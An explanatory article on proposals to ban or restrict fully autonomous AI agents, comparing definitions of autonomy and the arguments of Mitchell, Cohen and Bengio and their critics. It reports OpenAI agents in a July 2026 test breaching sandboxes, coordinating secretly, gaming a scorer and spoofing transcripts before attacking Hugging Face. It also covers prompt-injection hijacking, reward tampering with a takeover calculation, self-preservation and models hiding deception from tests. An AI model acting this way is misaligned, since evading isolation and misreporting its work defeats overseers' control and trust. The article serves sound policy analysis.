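# Proposals to restrict or prohibit fully autonomous AI agents

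## AI agents and how the proposals to limit them arose

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, chooses its own steps towards it and carries them out with software tools or other means. For example, an agent can buy a plane ticket, while a chatbot only describes the available flights. Since 2024 some researchers have argued that the law should limit how far such systems may act without human control, and some legislators have begun to write bills on keeping AI systems under control. Most of the concern is about fully autonomous agents, which act with no effective human control over their steps. The proposals define "fully autonomous" in different ways, and what they would restrict depends heavily on the definition.

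Three kinds of rule dominate the debate. A prohibition forbids building or running a certain kind of agent, whatever precautions the developer takes. A licence is official permission that a developer needs before building or deploying an agent or model, and the authorities can withdraw it. A required approval makes an agent stop before certain actions until a person allows the specific action.

### The loop

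Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that reads text and produces more text. On its own, the model cannot take actions such as making a booking. It becomes an agent when engineers connect it to an ordinary program called a scaffold, which gives it a goal and a list of tools, such as a web search, a calendar or a payment form. When the model outputs a request for a tool, the scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before making its next request. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit on time or cost.

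*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reduces one kind of AI agent to a single line of code that executes the next step for as long as the system judges that it should continue. The developers still decide which functions exist, but the system decides which of them to run, when, and how.

Suppose a user types, "Book me a return flight to Lisbon for the conference on the 12th, and a hotel near the venue, for under £600." The agent might work through the loop like this.

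| Turn | What the agent does | What it could ask a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the request and drafts a plan | Is this what you meant? |
| 2 | Opens the calendar and finds a meeting on the afternoon of the 11th | May I read your calendar? |
| 3 | Searches for flights and compares fares | Nothing much; a search changes nothing |
| 4 | Settles on the cheapest fare, which is non-refundable | Will a non-refundable ticket do? |
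| 5 | Enters the card details and pays | Pay this airline £310 now? |
| 6 | Reads several hotel pages and reserves a room with free cancellation | Reserve this one? |
| 7 | Moves the meeting that clashes and emails the four people in it | Send this in your name? |
| 8 | Judges the task finished and reports back | Is the result right? |

Turns 5 and 7 are consequential actions, meaning that their effects are serious or hard to undo. The airline keeps the money and nobody can unsend the emails, so a compulsory stop would most obviously go at these turns. But the choice of a non-refundable fare, which costs the user money, comes at turn 4. Someone who sees only a price and a button at turn 5 will approve that fare without knowing it is non-refundable. The user also never mentioned the meeting. The agent worked out that it was in the way, because agents are meant to break a goal into subtasks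 and carry out each one.

Turn 6 has a different problem, because the model reads the text of a hotel's web page through the same channel as everything else, and a stranger can plant instructions in that text. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of "hijacking", in which a malicious third party instructs an agent to pass on confidential information. A user who approves the room has no reason to suspect that anything else happened on that turn.

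It also matters whether the scaffold or the model decides when to ask the user for approval. A developer can write the scaffold so that it holds every payment request until the user clicks to approve it, regardless of the model's judgement. If the developer instead lets the model decide when to ask, the safeguard is only as good as the model. The scaffold's check covers only the tools that the developer thought to put behind it, so an agent that can write and run new code may reach the same result without triggering the check. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "fully autonomous" for systems that write and run new code beyond preset limits.

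### How long agents work unaided

People use this phrase for two quantities and often confuse them. The simpler one is running time, which is how long an agent works before it stops or somebody steps in. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that by late 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace chat app in that time. That is a developer's claim about its own product. Running time is also a poor measure of a task's difficulty, because an agent can spend hours without making progress.

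The other quantity is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. METR states that this is not how long an agent can act by itself. Agents typically work several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a task that takes an expert twelve hours may take an agent far less.

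*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the 50% figures for software tasks. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, managed tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. The Opus 4.6 figure is very uncertain, with a METR confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and left METR with few that could show the upper limit of its ability. When METR added a still stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

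There are other reasons to treat the curve with caution. METR timed human experts on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though the two jumps look the same size on METR's chart.

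A model's chance of success at its 50% horizon varies from task to task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. Models' ability is still growing exponentially on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but they lag behind people on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its researchers found none of the designs useful.

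Figures from inside the companies are lower than the benchmark figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from November, estimates how often agents finish the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. These rates would put the 50% time horizon at OpenAI at roughly two hours.

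A user who lets an agent spend money unsupervised needs it to be reliable. Naam's sceptical essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates the length of task that agents inside the companies complete 80% of the time. The estimate is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment to OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. METR's own 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview is 4 hours, on his reading of the chart. METR's caveats suggest there would be some gap. Its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and it has found that agents do worse on messier ones. Its human experts are also new to the task, whereas a company's researchers know the project and finish sooner, so the same task counts as shorter.

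Together, these numbers suggest that agents can keep running for much longer than people can rely on them to get things right. None of them directly measures how many actions an agent takes between human checks, which is what an approval rule would govern.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the attacker was a combination of a GPT model and an unreleased model, both from OpenAI. The attack came out of an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks.

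*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days that OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unsanctioned shared message board. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, although OpenAI had placed each of them in a separate sandbox, a closed computing environment. A secondary account, noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, reports that the board carried more than 70,000 messages and that 700 agents joined the attack.

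The investigators, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. According to their reconstruction, the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, adds that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test, and that they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheating. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. This smaller finding may matter most for human oversight, because a supervisor who reads an agent's record of its own steps relies on that record being true.

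It is unclear how much this shows about agents in general. OpenAI's test prompted the models "to pursue advanced exploitation", so they attacked because they were told to, and an agent that books travel has no such instruction. But OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and inside the test, and both barriers failed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the episode "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one.

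### From the 2024 article to the bills

Proposals to limit AI agents are older than most of the products. In April 2024 Michael Cohen and four co-authors published *Regulating advanced artificial agents* in the journal *Science*. They wanted governments to stop developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, their term for algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those expected to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Companies began to market AI agents in earnest at the end of that year. In early 2025 Mitchell and colleagues, who all worked at Hugging Face at the time, published a position paper opposing the development of fully autonomous agents, and a group around the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published one arguing for AI that explains and predicts but does not act. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly placed export controls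 on two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way round the safeguards of one of them, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require a "kill switch" in the most powerful models. By November, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), requirements for independent audits were slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiation in Congress.

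The Lieu–Moran bill aims to ensure that somebody can stop powerful AI systems once they are running. It would not prohibit them or require a licence or approval. The bill came about a week after Hugging Face's announcement, which is quick for Congress, so the incident may have influenced the launch more than the text.

On 5 November, METR added another worry to the debate with a study of Anthropic based on eleven weeks inside the company. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's use of its own AI in research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Researchers had long warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement, and some who had thought it distant changed their minds. Outsiders cannot check the estimate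 properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it called proprietary. Mother Jones also points out that groups like METR get only as much access as company policy allows.

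## What counts as a fully autonomous agent

According to *Defining AI Agents* (September 2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, nobody yet operates a fully autonomous agent. Earlier that year, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rated 30 widely used agents and placed several products already on sale at or near the top level of a five-level scale, at which the agent acts with full autonomy and the user only watches. Both can be right because they use different definitions. Depending on the definition, a ban on fully autonomous agents could affect no products or force well-known ones off the market.

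People do not agree on what an agent is. CSET's *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a workshop report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, offers four characteristics in place of a definition, including the pursuit of more complex goals and independent planning. Systems have these characteristics to different degrees, so a legislator who wants to regulate only fully autonomous systems must decide how to measure autonomy and what level counts as full.

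### How much of the program the model controls

Mitchell and colleagues rate a system by how much of its program the model controls.

| Level | What the model does | What people decide | What the system decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that has no effect on what the program does next | Everything | Nothing |
| Router | Chooses which of several preset paths the program follows | How functions work | When they run |
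| Tool call | Chooses a function and the inputs to give it | What functions do | How they run |
| Multi-step agent | Chooses the next step and whether to continue | Which functions exist | Which to run, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | Nothing | Everything |

The agent that booked the Lisbon trip is a multi-step agent. It decides when to search, when to pay and when it has finished, but it can use only the calendar, search, payment and email functions that a developer gave it. If the developer also lets it write and run its own scripts, it becomes a fully autonomous agent.

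The paper's text defines full autonomy more narrowly than this table does. In the table, an agent is fully autonomous if it can write and run new code. In the introduction, Mitchell and colleagues reserve the term for systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". In a passage on autonomous weapons, they describe full autonomy as the point at which people cede all control. The latest version of the paper contains all three definitions, which cover different systems.

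The difference matters most for coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run programs. Under the table's wording, nearly all such products are already fully autonomous. Yet Staufer and colleagues found that several command-line agents ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing a file or running a command. A person who reads and approves each command has some control. The table doesn't cover this arrangement, because its sample code for the top level creates a program and runs it immediately.

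The introduction's wording would exempt many coding agents, but how many depends on what counts as a predefined constraint. A developer may run the agent on a machine without internet access, or forbid it to touch files outside one folder. If such limits count, most coding agents are probably exempt. Even an agent with no special limits usually runs under a user account with restricted permissions, and if those restrictions also count, almost nothing is fully autonomous. If only a fixed list of functions counts, the introduction's wording means the same as the table's.

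Mitchell and colleagues' reasoning supports the narrower wording. They point out that at the lower four levels, developers control the code an agent can reach and can limit a security breach by, for example, blocking contact with third parties. An agent that writes new code can cause breaches its developers did not foresee. But developers can also disconnect a coding agent's machine from the network, which blocks contact with third parties whatever code the agent writes, if the isolation works.

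### What the user can still do

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name each level after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
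|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and may suggest actions | Plans the work and makes the decisions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and carries out its share of the work | Edits the plan, divides up the tasks and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and carries out the task, and asks for advice | Gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may be unable to take over |
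| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle that it cannot resolve | Supplies passwords and approves consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision and works around obstacles | Reads the activity log and can use an emergency off-switch |

The same model with the same tools can work at any of these levels. For the Lisbon trip, a level 3 agent would ask what kind of ticket the user wants. A level 4 agent would choose the non-refundable ticket and ask only for permission to pay. A level 5 agent would pay without asking.

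Feng and colleagues call only level 5 agents fully autonomous. The user keeps an off-switch even at that level, so people have not ceded all control to the agent. Some products may lack an off-switch. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop 4 of the 30 agents in the index, including IBM's watsonx and HubSpot's Breeze, though one may exist that the companies have not described publicly.

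The index's ratings use this scale. Perplexity's Comet, a browser that carries out tasks on websites, rates between 4 and 5 because the user cannot easily intervene after sending a request. Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, rates between 1 and 3 while an employee is setting up an agent, and 5 once a change in the company's data can start the agent automatically. Chat assistants rate 1 in ordinary conversation and between 3 and 5 in "deep research" mode, in which they search and read at length before writing a report. A law that used the scale would have to classify each way of running a product, since one product can cover nearly all the levels.

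### Planning ability and unaided steps

Cohen and colleagues are concerned about highly capable agents, whereas an agent can rate 5 on the user's-role scale even if it is bad at its job. Their long-term planning agents would plan over long periods far more effectively than people do, and would have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control. Such an agent could mislead the person who approves its actions, so human approval does little to reassure anyone who accepts this argument. Their definition therefore takes no account of the user's role.

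Current agents do not seem to count as fully autonomous, since OpenAI's own agents still fail at most research tasks that would take a person between half a day and a full day. It is hard to say at what point a future agent would count, because nobody has a direct measure of planning ability over months or years.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes measuring autonomy by the number of consecutive actions an agent takes before a person steps in. He thinks a long sequence can be dangerous even if each action in it is harmless, because longer sequences make more outcomes possible, including more dangerous ones.

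Osogami leaves open what counts as an action. A regulator could count everything, including the words a model generates while it reasons, or only actions with tangible effects, such as calls to outside software or contact with people. He would have developers and deployers define the unit themselves and explain it to the regulator. This is a problem with coding agents, which can put a thousand operations into one script and run it as a single action. Osogami's partial answer is that an agent is not fit for deployment if its possible actions are so open-ended that nobody can ensure each one is safe. On a strict reading, that would rule out most general-purpose coding agents, regardless of how many steps they take.

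### Five hard cases

The definitions give different answers for the following systems:

- A coding agent works overnight on an isolated machine with no network connection. The user can switch it off but cannot send it messages.
- The Lisbon agent stops before each payment to ask permission, but its user has switched on automatic approval.
- A conventional trading program buys and sells shares thousands of times a day, following fixed rules that programmers wrote.
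- Ten agents with fixed tools report to an eleventh agent, which approves or rejects their actions. The person who set the goal can only watch or switch off the whole group.
- A research agent searches and reads documents for hours and then gives its user a summary. It cannot change any file or account, and the user cannot redirect it while it works.

| Case | Writes and runs new code | Does so beyond preset constraints | User can only observe | Plans far better than people | Takes many steps unaided |
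|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated coding agent | Yes | No, while the isolation holds | Yes | No | Only if steps inside the machine count |
| Agent with automatic approval | No | No | No, by design | No | Yes |
| Trading program | No | No | No, because it has no AI model | No | Yes |
| Agents under a supervising agent | No | No | Only the supervisor | No | Yes, if the group's steps count together |
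| Agent that only reads | No | No | Yes | No | Only if searches count |

The planning column has the same answer in every row because it reflects what agents can do today. Adding a good enough planner would change the answer to "yes" for every case except the trading program, regardless of the planner's tools or its user's role.

Isolating an agent does not change its level on the scale based on the user's role. Feng and colleagues say that a closed environment may justify building a level 5 agent, but it is still a level 5 agent. If full autonomy means running code beyond preset constraints, however, isolation determines whether an agent counts as fully autonomous, which is a weakness in practice. A regulator using that definition might have classed the agents that attacked Hugging Face as semi-autonomous at the start of OpenAI's test and as fully autonomous a few days later, though OpenAI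 had not decided to change anything. A rule that applies before an agent runs would have to specify how strong the isolation must be.

Automatic approval lets an agent that was designed to ask permission act without anyone reading its requests. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by an agent's design, so the Lisbon agent stays at level 4 even when used this way. The user can also switch manual approval back on, which a level 5 agent does not allow. Feng and colleagues worry about approvers who lose interest and agree to everything, but automatic approval involves no approver. Osogami wants an agent that has reached its limit to continue only under a person's careful supervision, so an automatic "yes" presumably would not restart his count. A legislator concerned with use rather than design would have to decide whether the developer who offers the setting or the user who turns it on is responsible.

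Most people would not think of the trading program as an AI agent, and two of the definitions exclude it. Mitchell and colleagues' scale covers only systems that use machine-learned models, and Feng and colleagues' agents contain at least one AI model. If the trading firm replaced one fixed rule with a small learned model that predicts prices, the program would qualify as an AI agent and its user would be an observer, even though the program might trade almost exactly as before. Osogami uses the older textbook definition, in which an agent is anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. Read literally, this definition covers the trading program, so his rule would need an exemption for conventional software.

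Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI, as long as it made the initial request. In the supervised group, the ten working agents therefore rate level 4, even though no human approves anything they do, and only the supervisor rates level 5. A legislator who adopted this scale would need to specify that the approver must be a person. Otherwise a developer could avoid the top level for most of its agents by adding an agent to supervise them.

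Osogami avoids this problem by recording the whole group's actions in a graph and limiting the graph's size. If there is no central controller to collect the record, he wants the agents to tell one another what they have done. OpenAI had intended its sandboxes to prevent that kind of communication, so a developer might not be able to both isolate agents and count their joint actions. Osogami says he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

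An agent that only reads can rate 5 on the user's-role scale, although it cannot buy or delete anything. Staufer and colleagues would leave it out of their index, which requires an agent to have write access to a computer and to make at least three tool calls by itself. That seems sensible for a list of influential products, but reading can still cause harm. Opening a web page sends a request to somebody else's server, and an attacker who has planted instructions on one page could try to make the agent include private information in the address of the next. A rule that exempted read-only agents would need to cover what they send out as well as what they can change.

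### Autonomy, capability and access

These cases are difficult partly because people use "autonomous" for three separate properties. Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person deciding or checking its steps. Capability is how well it does those steps. Access is what it can reach, such as files, bank accounts and other people's servers. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision, so it has a lot of autonomy and very little access. They contrast it with an agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback.

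It is hard to measure autonomy without also measuring capability. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks without help and rating it 5 if it succeeds often enough. If it fails, a helper gives approvals in the next round and more substantial advice in the round after that, until the agent reaches the required success rate. An incompetent agent that never asks for help or approval would fail the first round and so not be rated 5, even though its user could only watch. The test measures how much help an agent needs, but Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how much user involvement its developers designed it to have.

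An agent's capability is also hard to determine because it depends on more than the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers make agents more reliable by adding stored memory, reusable instructions and standard connections to tools. They can do this without changing the model. A regulator that tests only the model could therefore underestimate what the agent can do, and a small firm could push an agent over a legal threshold without training a model.

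Lawmakers must choose whether to regulate capability, autonomy or access because each choice puts the duty on different people. A rule about capability falls mainly on the company that trains the model, although Zhou and colleagues' review suggests it should also cover firms that build on the model. A rule about autonomy falls on whoever designs the product, and perhaps on users who change its settings. A rule about access falls on whoever connects the agent to a bank account or a company database.

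The choice of definition also affects how easily a company can comply without making its agent safer. Feng and colleagues imagine a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself and a level 4 agent that can do so once its user clicks to approve. They consider the two about equally risky. If a law banned only level 5, the developer could add the approval step and keep selling nearly the same product.

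Access is probably the best basis for a rule about payments or deletions, since an agent that cannot reach an account cannot empty it, however capable or unsupervised it is. A ban meant to prevent AI systems from escaping human control also needs a test of capability. Without one, it would cover a simple calculator that runs unsupervised but miss a highly capable planning system that asks for permission.

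## The argument for a prohibition and the objections to it

Two groups of researchers have called for a ban. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people run more risk the more control they hand over to an agent. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent that plans well enough would have an incentive to escape human control. The first argument rests on an agent's autonomy and the second on its capability, so an objection that refutes one may not refute the other.

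### The argument from lost control

Mitchell and colleagues' argument has four steps:

1. The risks to people grow as an agent becomes more autonomous.
2. The gravest risks are to safety, which includes human life, and they make other risks worse.
3. Semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of benefits and risks.
4. So developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

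As evidence for the first step, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents' abilities, benefits and harms from industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They picked out the recurring benefits and settled on 14 values that agents might serve or damage. Then they reasoned about what happens to each value as a system moves up their five-level scale, from a program that only processes text to an agent that writes and runs new code.

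Some risks exist at every level because they come from the underlying model, such as a language model's tendency to produce convincing falsehoods. Others grow with autonomy. In the main text, nine values simply get worse as autonomy rises: accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness. The other five can go either way:

- Assistiveness can improve because a more autonomous agent needs less guidance, but the agent may also replace employees.
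- Efficiency improves if the agent is accurate. An inaccurate one leaves a trail of errors that takes a long time to fix.
- Equity suffers if agents take people's jobs, although an agent that makes a workplace fairer could help it keep its staff.
- Relevance can improve because the agent has more freedom to search, but tailoring results to one person can reinforce that person's prejudices.
- Sustainability suffers because the models consume energy and water, but an autonomous agent may find environmental solutions that people would miss.

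Unlike the main text, the appendix says that greater autonomy only makes equity worse and can affect humanlikeness either way. It seems right about humanlikeness, because the main text notes that even the simplest systems can seem uncannily human and gives no reason why autonomy would make this worse.

The appendix also describes each value at each level. Here are some of its entries for the top two levels, in shortened form.

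| Value | Multi-step agent | Fully autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Errors build up into misleading conclusions that are hard to spot | Acts on fictional scenarios that nobody can check or correct |
| Privacy | Complex data flows allow detailed profiles of users | Unrestricted access to all available data, and unrestricted sharing |
| Safety | Nobody can predict or prevent the risks from complex interactions | No limit on harmful actions |
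| Trust | Nobody can validate the agent's chains of actions | Nobody can establish whether the agent is trustworthy |
| Assistiveness | Manages whole workflows, but may make significant decisions that need review | Automates complex processes completely, but could make major decisions without oversight |
| Sustainability | May find new climate solutions, but uses a lot of resources | May find breakthrough solutions, but with no limit on the resources it uses |

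This method can identify plausible harms but cannot measure how often they happen. That would require giving one agent the same tasks with and without supervision and comparing the damage. Mitchell and colleagues do not report such a comparison, so their first step rests on reasoning and the opinions they collected.

The reasoning is strongest on safety. Actions that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination. An agent that works through an ordinary screen and mouse can delete files or spend money on a stored credit card as its user would, without setting off any warning. It may also find a way around a guardrail. Safety failures can then lead to other failures. People trust an agent that is usually right and give it their data, and a hijacker who steals the data can use it to ruin their reputations or find new targets.

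The Hugging Face attack supports part of this. OpenAI had put each agent in its own sandbox, but the agents still worked together in a way the sandboxes should have prevented.

### Automation that is safer than people

The claim that risk grows with autonomy is not true in general if some automated systems are safer than the people they replace. Mitchell and colleagues themselves suggest possible examples, such as robots that could defuse bombs, remove poisons or work in dangerous factories. They also note that mood, hunger and lack of sleep do not make software inconsistent.

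Driverless cars are a harder case for supporters of a prohibition. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and had the best safety results, while Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively and did worse. The comparison does not include human drivers, so it does not prove that the cars are safer than people. But Waymo and Cruise were aiming for much the same degree of autonomy, which suggests that safety also depends a great deal on the developer's care.

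Defenders of a ban can reply that a driverless car does one job and cannot write and run new code, so it falls short of the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale even though the passenger can only watch. This reply supports a ban on agents that write their own code, but a ban based on the user's role would still need an exception for any automated system with a better record than people.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This is a good argument for putting a person with an independent source of information in charge of nuclear weapons. It is a weaker argument for human control of other decisions, where the person may know only what the agent reports. One case in which people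 caught an error also doesn't show how often people introduce errors.

### Is semi-autonomy a better bargain?

The appendix weakens the claim that semi-autonomous systems have a better balance of benefits and risks than fully autonomous ones. A multi-step agent is semi-autonomous, yet by the appendix's account nobody can predict or prevent its safety risks or validate its chains of actions. If that is true, a ban should also cover multi-step agents, including the travel agent that booked the Lisbon trip and many others on sale. If it is exaggerated, the even bleaker entries for fully autonomous agents may be exaggerated too.

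The best defence of drawing the line at full autonomy is that agents below that level can use only the code their developers gave them, so the developers can close off particular dangers in advance. Mitchell and colleagues also say that the balance of benefits and risks depends on the task and on how people take part, so they do not claim that every semi-autonomous system is safe.

In their conclusion, they go further and deny that fully autonomous agents have any clear benefit. Developments since 2025 make that hard to accept if an agent only has to write and run new code to count as fully autonomous. Coding agents now do this routinely, and OpenAI's agents finish some of the company's own research tasks without help. Their claim is easier to defend for agents that run code beyond preset constraints, since OpenAI and other developers try to keep their agents within such constraints.

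Mitchell and colleagues also consider the case for full autonomy. Its supporters hope that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual work, would help solve problems such as hunger and climate change, and some argue that it would have to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over any such system. That seems sensible, but it assumes that a system under human control could deliver most of the benefits, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

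### The argument from incentives

Cohen and colleagues' argument does not depend on how much control people choose to hand over. It runs as follows:

1. A capable agent that plans to collect as much reward as possible has an incentive to deceive people who could withhold the reward, and to take them out of the loop.
2. The incentive applies to long-term planning agents in general, whether or not developers trained them with rewards.
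3. Tests of a sufficiently capable agent of this kind are unlikely to reveal the danger.
4. So the law should not allow developers to build such agents.

The argument starts with reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program receives a numerical reward for good results and adjusts itself to earn more. To see how the incentive arises, suppose an agent earns 0.9 points for each step on which it does its job properly. It has 1,000 steps left, and at each one there is a 1% chance that its operators will switch it off for good. It can expect about 90 points in total.

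The agent could instead spend 50 steps, earning nothing, trying to take over the computer that awards the points. If it succeeds, it gives itself a full point on each of the remaining 950 steps. If it fails, it gets nothing. An agent that maximises points should make the attempt if its chance of success is above about 9.5%.

If the operators could never switch the agent off, honest work would bring 900 points, and a takeover would be worth trying only with at least a 95% chance of success. Most of the incentive therefore comes from people's power to stop the agent. It also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. If the operators can switch it off but it plans only 100 steps ahead, honest work brings about 57 points and a takeover at most 50, so a takeover would not be worth trying even if it were certain to succeed. This is why the focus is on agents that plan well over long periods.

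Bengio, Cohen and colleagues give the general version in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They use "reward tampering" to mean an AI gaining control of the mechanism that rewards it. If tampering is feasible, they write, the best way for an AI to maximise reward is to tamper and to preserve itself so that the rewards keep coming. For the proof, they rely on *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, a 2022 paper by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne.

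### Do real agents have this incentive?

The result applies to an agent that chooses its actions to maximise future reward, and today's agents may not fit that description. Developers first train a language model to predict text that people wrote, then use rewards to adjust it. The rewards make some behaviour more likely, but the finished model does not necessarily pursue reward.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that rewarding a system for a single objective over a long period is notorious for producing bad behaviour. They mention a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling the same area for points and never finishing the race. But they expect agents built this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible tried to steal them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it.

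Bengio and colleagues have two answers that do not depend on an agent pursuing reward. The first is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that produces the right behaviour in training but the wrong behaviour later. Whatever the goal is, the agent is more likely to achieve it if nobody switches it off. The second is that a model trained on human writing may pick up the ordinary human drive for self-preservation. Such a model could become far more effective than a person because many copies can run at once and exchange information quickly.

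These answers support the claim that the incentive extends to planners in general, but they are weaker than the proof, which gives the best strategy for a reward maximiser. For other systems, Bengio and colleagues offer arguments and case studies that they think strongly suggest self-preservation is likely to emerge. Whether it does depends on what a particular system has learned, which is hard to find out.

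Recent evidence gives the incentive argument some support. Bengio and colleagues report that one of a leading AI developer's models tried and failed to tamper with its reward. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent days trying to get a test's scoring program to accept their cheating, which resembles what the theory predicts. The incident also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation, because agents pursuing a narrow objective were effective enough to attack another company.

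But OpenAI had prompted its agents to attack, and trying to fool a scorer is very different from trying to remove the people in charge. The attack also doesn't show that anyone is close to building the planners that Cohen and colleagues have in mind. The longest time horizons METR has measured are still in hours, and it measured them on self-contained tasks.

### What tests can reveal

Cohen and colleagues' case for a ban depends heavily on the claim that tests would miss the danger. If tests could show which planners were safe, regulators could test planners instead of banning them. The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, where Cohen was a research fellow, said in its announcement of the *Science* article that testers may have to give an AI system an opportunity to bypass human control to find out whether it would try.

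Osogami describes a similar dilemma in testing advanced agents. A test in the real world could cause irreversible harm. In an artificial setting, the agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave well, as people do in job interviews, then pursue its own objectives after release.

The obvious objection is that researchers keep finding dangerous behaviour in tests. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which leading models showed deceptive tendencies, and others which suggest that models become more prone to deception when trained with more computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor note that evaluations of powerful models already routinely look for deception. They treat it as an engineering problem in which testers have some advantages, because researchers can examine the inside of a model and better AI also helps to detect deception.

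These findings support the claim that models can come to work against people. They also weaken the claim that tests would not reveal it, because an experiment that catches a model deceiving people is evidence that tests can detect deception.

Cohen and colleagues can reply that they were writing about much more capable agents. Researchers have caught only the models that failed to hide their behaviour. A better planner might hide it, so a test that found no such behaviour would mean less as agents improved. Examining a model's internals could help, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in interpretability methods.

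The reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to check. Cohen and colleagues can say that an agent caught deceiving was not good enough to hide it, and that an agent not caught may have hidden it successfully. Nobody seems to have built such a planner yet, so the experiments of the last two years could not have refuted their claim.

Those experiments do show how to interpret a test. A bad result proves that the agent can do the thing being tested for and sometimes will, but a good result is much less informative if the agent may have known it was being tested. Even someone who doubts the rest of the argument would be wrong to allow a highly capable agent on the basis of good results alone.

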